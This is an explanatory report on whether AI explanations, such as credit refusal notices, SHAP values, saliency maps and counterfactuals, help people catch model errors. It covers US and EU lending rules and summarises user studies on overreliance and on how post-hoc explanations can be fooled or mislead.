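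| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Gap | Average of all applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account balance | 5 | 14 | −9 | 12 | −7 |
| Length of credit history | 9 | 13 | −4 | 18 | −9 |
| Income | 17 | 12 | +5 | 14 | +3 |
| Recent credit applications | 10 | 11 | −1 | 12 | −2 |
| Total | 41 | 50 | −9 | 56 | −15 |

The first method ranks her account balance highest, and the second ranks her credit history highest. The regulation allows either method. If the lender lists several reasons, she will see both factors, but if it lists only one, the method determines which record she checks. The commentary doesn't require a specific number of reasons, though it suggests that more than four are unlikely to help.

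When a model and a loan officer both assess an applicant, the reasons for refusal must come from the stage that the applicant failed. If the applicant passed the scoring stage but the officer refused the loan, the lender must give the factors that the officer reviewed.

The notice need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a lender can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The commentary also doesn't require the lender to show the figure it recorded or say what figure would have been enough. The applicant whose bank recorded $4,000 instead of $40,000 may see only "account balance". She might guess that the bank has the wrong figure, or she might conclude that her actual balance was too low.

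An applicant's rights also depend on where the data came from. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of a lender that reviews an applicant's rental history. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a disclosure when the information came from someone other than the applicant or the lender's own files. A mistake in the lender's own records can therefore be harder to discover than one in a credit bureau's report.

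Colorado's new AI law should narrow this gap when it takes effect. Banks there will have to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan or account, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). The state has now adopted rules that also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026).

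### The CFPB's withdrawn guidance on algorithms

In its 2022 circular, the CFPB concluded that the law did not permit lenders to use algorithms so complex that the lenders could not identify the specific reasons for a refusal, and that not understanding their own methods was no defence. Lenders that relied on post-hoc explanations had to be able to validate them, which the bureau warned might be impossible for some models.

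A second circular, the CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements* (2023), states that lenders using AI cannot rely on the checklist of common reasons in the bureau's sample form when none of its reasons is accurate or specific.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025). It withdrew 67 documents in all, according to the National Consumer Law Center's (NCLC) *Consumer Financial Protection Act*. The bureau said it would issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on companies. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final". It complained that past guidance had often gone beyond the law, but raised no specific objection to either circular on algorithms.

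The withdrawal did not change the act or Regulation B. Lenders must still name the factors they actually scored, and a lender that cannot do so still breaks the rules. But the commentary has no warning as explicit as the circular's about validating post-hoc explanations. The CFPB also said it was cutting its own enforcement to what statutes require. State attorneys general and other federal regulators can still act, but a lender that sends inaccurate reasons probably faces less risk of enforcement than it did in 2023.

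### Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive

EU countries have had to apply the Consumer Credit Directive's new rules since 20 November 2026. Under Article 18(8), a consumer whose assessment involved automated processing can demand the explanation described earlier and ask the lender to review its decision. Górski also points to Article 18(3), which requires lenders to base the assessment on relevant and accurate information about the consumer's finances. An applicant who finds a wrong balance can therefore cite this rule against the lender.

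These rights add to those the Court of Justice recognised in SCHUFA and Dun and Bradstreet Austria. The new rights are only weeks old, so most of the evidence on whether applicants find mistakes still comes from the United States.

### How many credit reports contain errors?

The best figures on errors in credit reports come from a study that Congress ordered. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had volunteers check their reports from the three main credit bureaus and dispute any mistakes, then compared their old reports and scores with the new ones. According to *FTC Study Reports on Inaccuracies in Consumer Credit Reports*, a 2013 summary by the law firm Hunton, 1,001 people took part, and a study associate helped them find errors.

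| Result | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Found at least one error that might affect their score | 26% |
| Had at least one report changed after a dispute | 20% |
| Had a credit score change | 13% |
| Had a score change large enough to affect their access to credit or its terms | 5% |

Out of every 1,000 people who checked their reports, about 260 found a possible error that mattered and about 50 got a correction that could affect a loan. The percentages are smaller when researchers count reports instead of people, since each person has several. The Utah Legislature's *Comparison of Accuracy Studies of Credit Reports* gives the FTC's figure as 2.2% of reports. It also cites a 2011 study by the Policy & Economic Research Council, in which fewer than 1% of reports led to a correction that raised a score by 25 points or more.

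Even the lower figures would mean a large number of mistakes, since most adults in the country have a credit report. The figures support giving people access to their data, but they do not show that refusal notices expose errors. The FTC's participants started with their full reports and had help reading them. A refused applicant starts with a notice and has to understand it, request the report, find the mistake and dispute it, usually alone.

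Few people seem to dispute errors. The same Utah document cites a CFPB estimate from December 2012 that between 1.3% and 3.9% of consumers who actively used credit had disputed an item with a bureau. Comparing this with the FTC's 26% suggests that many errors go unchallenged, though the comparison is rough because the two figures come from different groups and people who aren't applying for a loan have little reason to check their reports.

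Disputes are not always resolved. In 2015 the FTC published a follow-up of 121 participants who still had at least one unresolved dispute. People also have more reason to dispute errors that hurt them, so the process will tend to miss errors that make a risky borrower look safe.

Researchers could test notices better by randomly varying what they contain. They could send half of refused applicants the reason "account balance" and the other half "account balance: $4,000", then count the successful corrections in each group. Colorado's law may provide a rougher version of this test if the same lender shows the data to applicants there but not in neighbouring states. The law could also reveal errors in lenders' own files, which the FTC did not examine.

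### An error near the applicant

An applicant may think the model has misjudged her even when the data are right. Freiesleben and colleagues examine whether common explanations could prove such an error. They trained a decision tree on 1,000 German loan records, each labelled as a good or bad credit risk. The tree rejected one applicant who asked for 1,344 Deutschmarks but would have approved her if she had asked for 1,382. LIME, the feature attribution method, also indicated that a larger request improved her chances.

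The researchers had deliberately let this tree grow without limit, so it fitted chance patterns in the data. It was right about 68% of new cases, while approving everyone would have been right about 70%. The example shows what an explanation can uncover in a bad model, but not how often banks use models this bad.

Even here, the explanation does not prove that the refusal was wrong, as an example adapted from the same paper shows. A bank wants to lend to anyone with a better than 50% chance of repaying, but its model estimates weaker applicants' chances at twice their true value.

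| | True chance of repaying | Model's estimate | Model's decision | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 20% | 40% | Refuse | Refuse |
| Very similar applicant | 26% | 52% | Approve | Refuse |

A counterfactual explanation would show the first applicant that a small change would have got her the loan. She could rightly object that the bank should treat two such similar people alike, and she would have found a real fault in the model. But the bank's mistake was to approve the other applicant, so fixing it would not get her a loan.

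Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for LIME and for anchors, which are conditions that were enough to determine the decision in similar cases. All these results also depend on the applicant's intuition about lending being correct. Most models make some errors on cases similar to most people's, so finding such an error is weak evidence about any one refusal.

Freiesleben and colleagues also separate two meanings of a wrong decision. A refusal can be wrong given the information in the file and the level of risk the bank has chosen to accept, or it can be wrong because the person would have repaid. Nobody can observe the second kind of error when the bank refuses the loan, a problem researchers also face with bail. An applicant therefore needs evidence that the bank should accept by its own standards, and Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds.

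### One refusal and three grounds for contesting it

The applicant from the earlier examples has a recorded balance of $4,000 and a score of 0.42 against a pass mark of 0.50. The new figures here are invented.

A bank could usually have built many models that were about as accurate as the one it chose but disagreed with it about some applicants. The differences come from choices that may be arbitrary, such as the random numbers used in training. Suppose the bank repeats its procedure 100 times, and 40 of the resulting models approve an applicant while 60 refuse her. Then 60 models are wrong if she deserves the loan and 40 are wrong if she doesn't, so a model picked at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about her.

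The models' disagreement shows that her refusal depended partly on luck and that the bank has little basis for confidence in it. It does not show that the refusal has at least a 40% chance of being wrong, because if refusal is the right answer, only the models that would have approved her are wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues treat the disagreement as a meaningful ground for contesting the decision. It seems a good reason for a person to look at her file again, but not enough to justify approving the loan automatically.

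**Incorrect data.** She asks to see the information the bank used and finds the $4,000 balance, but she can prove that she has $40,000. To know whether the mistake mattered, she also needs to be able to run the model on different inputs, which Freiesleben and colleagues call what-if access. If the corrected score is 0.61, the bank should reverse the refusal, because it could object only by doubting its own model. If the score rises only to 0.47, the bank should correct its records but can still refuse the loan.

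**Overlooked facts.** Suppose instead that the $4,000 is right. She has paid $1,900 a month in rent for six years without missing a payment, and the loan would cost her $600 a month. The model has no input for rent, so its refusal may be reasonable given its data but not once the bank knows about the rent.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove that considering more information cannot increase the expected number of wrong decisions if the bank predicts perfectly from the information it has. Real banks don't predict that well. A bank with no data on rent cannot calculate how much six years of rent payments should count, and applicants will mostly volunteer facts in their own favour. The researchers accept that the result would often be a negotiation. They think the bank should be most willing to listen when its model is inaccurate or its prediction is uncertain.

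The ordinary American notice helps with incorrect data, since "account balance" at least suggests where to look. It does not show her that other models would have approved her or give her a chance to send rent receipts. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle Europeans to all three kinds of evidence. Their case is fairly strong for overlooked facts, because people have a right to express their point of view. It is plausible for what-if access, since the Court of Justice has suggested that companies explain how different data would have changed the result. Requiring banks to report how many alternative models disagree would be a bigger step.

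These rights would also be costly. A bank would have to train extra models, respond to what applicants sent in and guard against people using what-if access to copy the model. Applicants might also learn which false answers would get them a loan, so the bank would have to verify the corrected figures. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that if a bank cannot support people who contest its decisions, perhaps it should not automate them.

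A loan officer who reviews a refusal could use the same evidence. There is less reason to expect feature attributions alone to help. In the investment game by Bauer and colleagues, described earlier, attributions sometimes led players, who were not loan officers, to rely too much on wrong predictions about borrowers.

### What applicants may read into a counterfactual

An applicant who accepts the refusal may misunderstand what would get her a loan next time. Besides the two assumptions described earlier, about saving more than $14,000 and growing older, Günther and colleagues suggest she might think the bank's advice also applies to people like her. She might tell a friend of about the same age, with a similar salary and little saved, that saving another $10,000 will be enough.

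Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual gives reliable information about the model's behaviour only if it also holds under small changes to either the applicant's present circumstances or the ones she is aiming for.

They illustrate the printed limits they propose with an example from an old German credit dataset. The card advises one applicant to save 100 Deutschmarks. It says that her housing and other loans make no difference, but that a new job or a change in the number of her dependants might. It also says that the same advice would go to similar applicants who are younger than 26 and a half, have no checking account and have saved less than 100 Deutschmarks.

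The paper shows that these assumptions can fail, but not how often people make them. Günther and colleagues tested no applicants and left user studies to future work. Those studies should also check whether people read the card, because participants in Spillner and colleagues' experiment paid little attention to explanations.

### Do lenders avoid models they cannot explain?

Notices might prevent errors even if no applicant reads them, if having to write them leads lenders to choose simpler models. Selbst and Barocas found signs of this in American lending. Górski cites European research in which financial institutions often preferred simple algorithms that their staff could easily work with. He also reports that legal duties are among the main reasons organisations adopt internal rules on explanation. In a survey of AI in legal practice, however, effectiveness mattered more than explanation.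 The evidence suggests that the law influences lenders, but it does not compare their models before and after a new duty.

Tools that extract reasons from complicated models could weaken that influence, since a lender would no longer need a simple model to write a notice. FinRegLab, a nonprofit research centre, worked with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford to test such tools on lending models. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) summarises the project. The tests covered tools from seven financial technology companies and free ones such as SHAP, according to *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, which presents some of the results. The researchers judged the tools on fidelity, consistency and usability. They examined whether the tools could supply the information needed for refusal notices and help a lender find a less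 discriminatory model.

FinRegLab's fact sheet *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* concludes that the tools "hold promise" and that regulatory guidance could encourage more consistent and responsible use. The CFPB went in the opposite direction when it withdrew its circulars. The tests examined what the tools produce but did not measure whether applicants who received the reasons corrected more mistakes.

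For the applicant, fidelity matters most. If the model refused her because of a wrong account balance but the explanation tool names her credit history as the reason, she will request her credit report, find nothing wrong with it and probably give up.

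## Do explanations describe what the model actually did?

An explanation that is not faithful to the model can mislead doctors, inspectors and refused applicants. Post-hoc explanations and the chains of thought that language models write are not guaranteed to be faithful. Since 2018, researchers have tested several popular explanation methods and found that some reveal very little about the model.

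### How SHAP divides a score

Even a correct calculation can leave the main reason unclear. For example, suppose a hypothetical model scores loan applicants on income and debt alone. If the average applicant scores 50 and one applicant scores 20, SHAP has to split the 30-point shortfall between her income and her debt.

The software first estimates the score that each fact would produce by itself. For income, it keeps her income but replaces her debt with the debts of people in a reference population, such as the bank's past applicants, and averages the resulting scores. The table shows the results for two reference populations with the same average score.

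| Facts taken from the applicant | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| None (the baseline) | 50 | 50 |
| Income only | 40 | 45 |
| Debt only | 45 | 35 |
| Both (her actual score) | 20 | 20 |
| **SHAP value of income** | **−17.5** | **−10** |
| **SHAP value of debt** | **−12.5** | **−20** |

With the first population, adding her income first lowers the score from 50 to 40, and adding her debt then lowers it to 20. Income costs her 10 points and debt 20. In the opposite order, debt lowers the score from 50 to 45 and income lowers it to 20, so debt costs 5 points and income 25. SHAP averages the two orders:

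income = (−10 − 25) / 2 = −17.5

debt = (−20 − 5) / 2 = −12.5

The same steps with the second population give −10 for income and −20 for debt. Her score is still 20, but the leading reason has changed from income to debt. If the bank's notice names only one reason, the choice of population determines whether she looks for a mistake in her payslips or her loan records. Both calculations are correct, but they compare her with different people, and the question "why was I refused?" doesn't specify which people to use.

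The SHAP values also don't show how income and debt interact. With the first population, income alone lowers her score by 10 points and debt alone by 5, so half of the 30-point loss comes from the combination, and SHAP splits that half equally between them. Replacing her income with incomes from the reference population would raise her average score by 25 points to 45, not by the 17.5 points that the SHAP value might suggest.

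*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) describes a further choice in how the software fills in an applicant's debts. It can draw them from everyone or only from people with the same income. The first option can create unrealistic applicants, such as a low-paid cleaner with a very large mortgage. The second can give weight to an input the model never uses, if that input correlates with one it does use.

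### Saliency maps and scrambled models

A simple way to check whether an explanation of an image model depends on the model at all is to replace the network's weights with random numbers. The weights hold everything the network has learned, so a saliency map that describes the network should then look very different. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran this test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replacing the weights one layer at a time, starting from the output.

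Two of the methods, Gradient and GradCAM, passed. The maps from two others, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, stayed the same however much of the network the researchers scrambled. Some methods fell in between. The values in their maps changed, including whether a region counted for or against the answer, but a viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph after the researchers scrambled several blocks of the network.

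The researchers also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks could only memorise the answers, and they did no better than guessing on new images. Guided BackProp still highlighted most of each handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it. Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, which traces the outlines in an image without using any model. Outlines tend to fall on the object that a person expects to matter, so a doctor could see a highlighted lung and conclude that the model had used it.

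Developers of new methods have since used the test to show that their maps depend on the model. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modified an existing method so that much of the outline disappears when the weights are random. But a method that passes on one network may fail on another. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) found that the results depended more on the model than on the explanation method. Passing the test also doesn't show that a map is accurate, because a map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong region.

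### Shortcuts that nobody suspected

People inspecting the COVID-19 classifiers used saliency maps to find shortcuts such as the laterality markers. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked how often this would work for someone who did not know what to look for. They planted shortcuts in the images. In one case, they pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, and trained a model that learned to estimate age from the tag. They also planted stripes and a blurred background, and repeated the tests with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

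If an inspector already suspected the tag and examined X-rays that had one, the maps confirmed the suspicion. No method was reliable for the blurred background. The researchers conclude that the maps gave no warning on X-rays without a tag, but their own figures are a little more favourable. For hand X-rays, three of the four methods produced maps that only weakly resembled those of a sound model (0.35 to 0.39 on a scale where 1 means identical). However, an inspector who has only the faulty model cannot make this comparison. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a reply from later the same year, argues that some methods may be able to detect unknown shortcuts.

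The maps also highlighted the tag when the model was not using it, so it mattered that DeGrave and colleagues checked what the maps suggested by swapping the markers between X-rays.

The 2022 paper also tested 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They rated how likely they were to recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings for a classifier that relied on a shortcut.

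| What participants saw | Not warned about shortcuts | Warned about shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency maps | 3 | 3 |
| The most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Effects of named concepts, such as stripes | 3 | 2 |

Adebayo and colleagues consider this a failure, because only people who had received a warning and seen the concept scores rejected the faulty model. Every kind of explanation did lower the median from 4 to 3, which is some protection, but 3 is the middle of the scale, and a developer in a hurry might proceed anyway. The concept method also works only if somebody thinks of the right concept to test.

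### When methods disagree

Explanation methods can disagree about the same decision, so running several may not make an inspector more confident. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same decision, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. One recalled a loan refusal where a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal according to one method and against it according to another.

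The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data with seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. Disagreement was generally stronger on German credit data with twenty inputs. On news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the most important words. On images, LIME and SHAP gave very similar results for which objects mattered, but the ratings from two methods that score individual pixels had almost nothing in common.

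Two explanation methods can disagree and both be correct, because they may measure different things. Some methods measure the effect of a tiny change in an input, while SHAP compares the applicant with other people. If her income is far below the level at which the model's score starts to rise, a small raise would not change her score, but her income could still be the main reason she scored below average. A notice that gives only "income" as the reason does not make clear whether it refers to the effect of a small change or to the comparison with other people.

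People who use these tools have no agreed way to choose between them. When Krishna and colleagues showed a second group pairs of conflicting explanations, about a third of the reasons people gave for choosing one were that its method was better in general, and another third were that the explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition is dangerous for an inspector. A researcher who chose that way between two explanations of the pneumonia model would have kept the one that didn't mention asthma.

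*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. That would make refusal notices easier to write, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

### Acceptable explanations for a biased model

A firm with something to hide can exploit the gap between an explanation and what the model actually did, and it may not have to say anything false.

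Developers often judge an explanation by its fidelity, meaning how often it predicts the model's output. An explanation with high fidelity can still be unfaithful, because it can misstate how the model reached that output. For example, a model might refuse everyone from one postcode and approve everyone else. If every applicant from that postcode had a short credit history and no other applicant did, the explanation "refused because of a short credit history" would fit every decision but give the wrong reason for every refusal.

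Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested how such explanations affect trust. They built a bail model that used race and gender, and wrote three simplified accounts of it. They showed 41 law students either the model's own rules or one of the accounts, and asked the students whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What participants saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
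|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules, including race and gender | 100% | 9.1% |
| Account with race, gender, past jail terms and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| Account with none of these four inputs | 97.3% | 70% |
| Account with past jail terms and missed court dates only | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten people, who were students rather than judges, but the gap between 9% and 88% is too large to be due to chance. The most persuasive explanation left out what the students objected to and added what they expected to see, yet it still predicted the model's output 98% of the time.

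Six other students could explore different explanations for themselves, for instance by asking how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one trusted the model. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that who chooses the questions affects whether people trust the model.

The standard tools can also produce misleading explanations. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) used data on criminal justice and credit to build models that discriminated by race or gender, but got LIME and SHAP to give innocuous reasons for most of the models' decisions. Both methods rely on a model's responses to artificial cases, which need not reflect how it treats real people. LIME was easier to fool than SHAP. The discrimination was so extreme that counting the real decisions by race or gender would have revealed it, which supports the sceptics' preference for testing.

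Giving people more information doesn't reliably help either. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), people who saw the fullest of three displays trusted a discriminatory model more than people who saw the most basic one. They also followed 89.3% of its wrong predictions, compared with 75.3% in the other two groups.

### What a rule would have to check

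A regulator who checks only that every refused applicant received a reason would learn almost nothing about whether the reasons were right. In the SHAP example, the bank could comply by naming either income or debt. It could also run several methods and send whichever result looked most respectable. Even an honest bank could mislead applicants if its staff preferred explanations that matched their intuition.

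The EU Court of Justice sets a higher standard by requiring companies to explain the procedure they actually applied. Enforcing it requires comparing the stated reasons with the model. A workable rule would require companies to choose and record their explanation method and reference population in advance, and to give inspectors access to the model and its real decisions. An inspector could then change an input the company cited as a reason, run the model again and see whether the score changed. Inspectors could also compare approval rates across groups, a check that doesn't depend on any explanation.

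### Can better methods close the gap?

Rudin argues that the most direct solution is to use a model that needs no separate explanation. Afroogh and colleagues would give up on post-hoc explanations, but they accept that interpretable models provide faithful explanations of their own. Developers are trying to build such models for images. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents a classifier designed to produce its own maps, which changed greatly when the researchers randomised its weights.

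People can see exactly how an interpretable model calculates its result, but it can still be unclear which reason should come first. The calculation behind the points score in the section on credit was fully visible, yet the score's leading reason changed with the comparison group.

Another solution is to attach a guarantee to the explanation. Günther and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could behave, beyond what the output already shows. They prove that explanations from common methods, including SHAP and counterfactuals, are not informative if the reader knows nothing else about the model. These explanations become informative if the firm can also guarantee that the model is simple or smooth, or that the explanation holds for similar cases.

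This result concerns what a reader can safely conclude from an explanation. Many real models may be smooth enough that the SHAP values a bank sends out aren't misleading. But the applicant can't know that unless the bank tells her, and the researchers find it hard to imagine that current post-hoc methods would satisfy Article 86 of the AI Act without such information.

In 2026, Günther and colleagues proposed explanation cards, which can warn users about a bad explanation but can't fix it. Their card for SHAP shows a doctor the values for the 50 patients most similar to hers. It also reports how much the predicted risk changes when the software alters only the age of each of those patients. If the range of changes is wide, she knows not to read the SHAP values as a guide to the effect of age.

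Other researchers are trying to protect against deliberate deception. *SHLIME* (2025), for instance, aims to make LIME and SHAP harder to fool. But a good score on a faithfulness test is not enough to provide this protection. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025), a study of models that detect hate speech, found no clear link between an explanation's faithfulness score and how well it revealed racial bias. Some methods scored better on faithfulness than close variants of themselves but were consistently worse at finding the bias.

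Defenders of post-hoc methods can also reply that an explanation need not describe the whole model to be useful. Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual. But a bank that tells a rejected applicant what to change usually can't promise that the change is the smallest one that would work. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) reviews proofs that for most kinds of model, no fast method is likely to find the smallest change in every case, and adds proofs that even getting close can be hard. A bank might truthfully tell an applicant to save another $10,000 when $3,000 would have been enough. The exceptions are decision trees and models whose score can move in only one direction as an input rises. Many American lenders already use the second kind.

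How much a partial explanation helps also depends on what is wrong with the model. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), explanations helped people recognise that a model was unfair when it used a protected characteristic directly, but made no significant difference when the bias came through a proxy, an input correlated with the characteristic. Explanations also made people's decisions less equal between men and women, even though they helped people see that the model was unfair. An applicant who sees only the reasons for her own refusal would find it hard to detect a proxy.

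## Under what conditions do explanations reduce errors?

An explanation can help someone make a decision even if it is unfaithful. If an AI system answers a factual question and quotes a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can check the answer against the quotation, however the system arrived at it. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve individual decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the advice. Most of the explanations that researchers have tested don't do this, which may be one reason the results are so weak. Other possible reasons are that most experiments never told participants when they were wrong, and that many explanations argued only for the AI's answer.

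### Checking has to be easier than doing the task

Fok and Weld compare a useful explanation to the solution of a puzzle that is hard to solve but easy to check. Finding the way out of a large maze is slow, but anyone can quickly see whether a path drawn on it crosses a wall. People who can check answers this way benefit even from an AI that is usually wrong. In one of their examples, a person working alone is right 80% of the time and the AI is right 10% of the time. If she accepts the AI's answer whenever she can see that it is right, and otherwise solves the problem herself, she will be right 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82% of the time.

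Fok and Weld also reviewed experiments on 29 tasks. By their count, the explanations made it possible to verify the AI's answer in only five, including mazes and trivia questions. In all five, people who saw the AI's advice with explanations did better than either people alone or the AI alone. The same was true in three other tasks, but in those, people did better even when they saw only the AI's answers and its confidence. It was not true in the remaining 21. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the tasks after the results were public, so it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

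Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues made predictions and tested them in five studies with 731 people in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022). A simulated AI suggested which of four exits led out of a maze, and it was right 80% of the time. When it was wrong, its path went through a wall. The table shows how each explanation affected overreliance, compared with naming the exit alone.

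| Explanation | Size of maze | Effect on overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted path | Small or medium | No clear change |
| Highlighted path | Large | Fell |
| Written directions ("left, up, right…") | Any | No clear change |
| Highlighted path that turns blue after crossing a wall | Large | Fell to zero, among 15 people |

In small mazes, people could find the exit without help, so the highlighting saved them little effort. Following written directions was about as much work as solving the maze. People also followed fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance depends partly on whether people decide checking is worth the effort.

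Mazes are close to a best case for explanations, because they have a definite answer and the researchers made every wrong path look wrong to anyone who followed it. The blue marking is even less realistic, because a system that could locate its own mistake could usually correct it. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) reports Vasconcelos's view that developers have few ways to produce explanations that are much easier to check than the task is to do.

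Many regulated decisions don't allow this kind of checking. No explanation lets a judge verify that a defendant will reoffend. A loan officer can see from a list of SHAP values how the model reached its score, but she would still have to assess the application herself to know whether the score was right. She can verify smaller things, though, such as whether the recorded balance matches the applicant's bank statement.

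Sometimes a person checking an AI's answer would also need to see the case for the alternatives. Fok and Weld predict, but did not test, that showing the path to one exit would not help someone verify which of three exits is nearest, while showing the paths to all three would. By the same reasoning, a doctor deciding between pneumonia and heart failure needs evidence about both. A short justification for each option may not be enough, since radiologists who saw GPT-4's list of five diagnoses usually followed the first suggestion even when it was wrong.

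### People need to find out whether they were right

Before the main task, the maze participants practised with the AI and learned after each practice maze whether they had been right. Such practice with feedback is unusual. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' review and found that only ten gave participants feedback during the main task. In a typical experiment, people made about 30 decisions in a single session, without practice or feedback.

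The table compares people who received AI advice with explanations to either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better. The differences are in standard deviations.

| | Number of estimates | Average difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help only when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is. This is plausible, since a doctor can hardly learn which of a system's reasons to distrust if she never finds out which of its answers were wrong.

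But the evidence is indirect, because no study gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. The studies with feedback may have used tasks that suited people better. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of explanations. Participants in Bansal and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, received feedback. According to Fok and Weld, they could outperform the AI when shown only its answers and confidence, so the explanations may have added nothing. Feedback may be necessary for explanations to help, but it isn't sufficient. Marusich and colleagues told participants after every decision whether they had been right, and explanations still made them follow more wrong predictions.

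Feedback is also hard to get in some of the jobs the laws cover, such as lending. An employer could partly make up for this by having staff practise on old cases with known answers.

### Thinking before seeing the advice

People who see the AI's advice immediately may never form their own opinion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways to prevent this. In one design, participants decided before they saw the advice and could then change their answer. In another, they saw the advice only if they clicked a button, and in the third they had to wait 30 seconds for it.

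The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, tried to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. The AI picked the right ingredient 75% of the time. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised, so a careful reader could notice if the AI had missed one. The table shows the results for picking the ingredient, with the three designs combined.

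| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Designs that encouraged thinking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice followed | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient picked when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right ingredient picked in all cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The designs clearly reduced overreliance, but when the AI was wrong, participants still did much worse than people working without AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute to participants also following the AI's correct advice less often.

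The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is the best. It also doesn't show that the explanations helped, since everyone who got advice also got an explanation. Making people think first might work just as well with an answer and no explanation.

The three designs burdened users only modestly. Users rated them more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, against 2.64) but not more difficult. Trust and liking fell significantly only among people who enjoy demanding mental work, who also benefited most. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using such designs only for the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. For example, when a score is close to the pass mark, a bank could make loan officers record a provisional decision before they see it.

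### Evidence that can count against the answer

Links to sources can help people reject a wrong answer, because a source may contradict it. For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 Americans eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers. An imaginary AI answered half the questions correctly.

| | Answer only | Answer and explanation | Answer and sources | All three |
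|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed (*a*) | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong answers followed (*b*) | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

(In the first column, participants followed wrong answers more often than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

In a study of 308 people, explanations made participants more likely to follow both correct and incorrect AI answers. Sources alone made them follow correct answers more often, by about 6 points, and incorrect answers less often, by 10 points, which is what a safety rule should aim for. However, 189 of the participants never opened a source. The links were also real and mostly accurate, which users of ordinary chatbots can't count on.

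Explanations alone would produce more correct decisions than sources alone once the AI was right more than about 75% of the time, assuming that the rates at which people follow right and wrong answers don't change with the AI's accuracy. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy might therefore choose the format that makes people follow the most wrong answers.

Some of the explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its population figures, 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at about half. People still followed wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it did not. Kim and colleagues did not create these contradictions deliberately, and only three questions had one, so those questions may just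 have been easier.

Written explanations may also distract people from the evidence. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which 208 participants could open the documents behind an AI's verdict on the same screen. Participants relied on these documents whether the AI was right or wrong, but used them less when they also had a written explanation.

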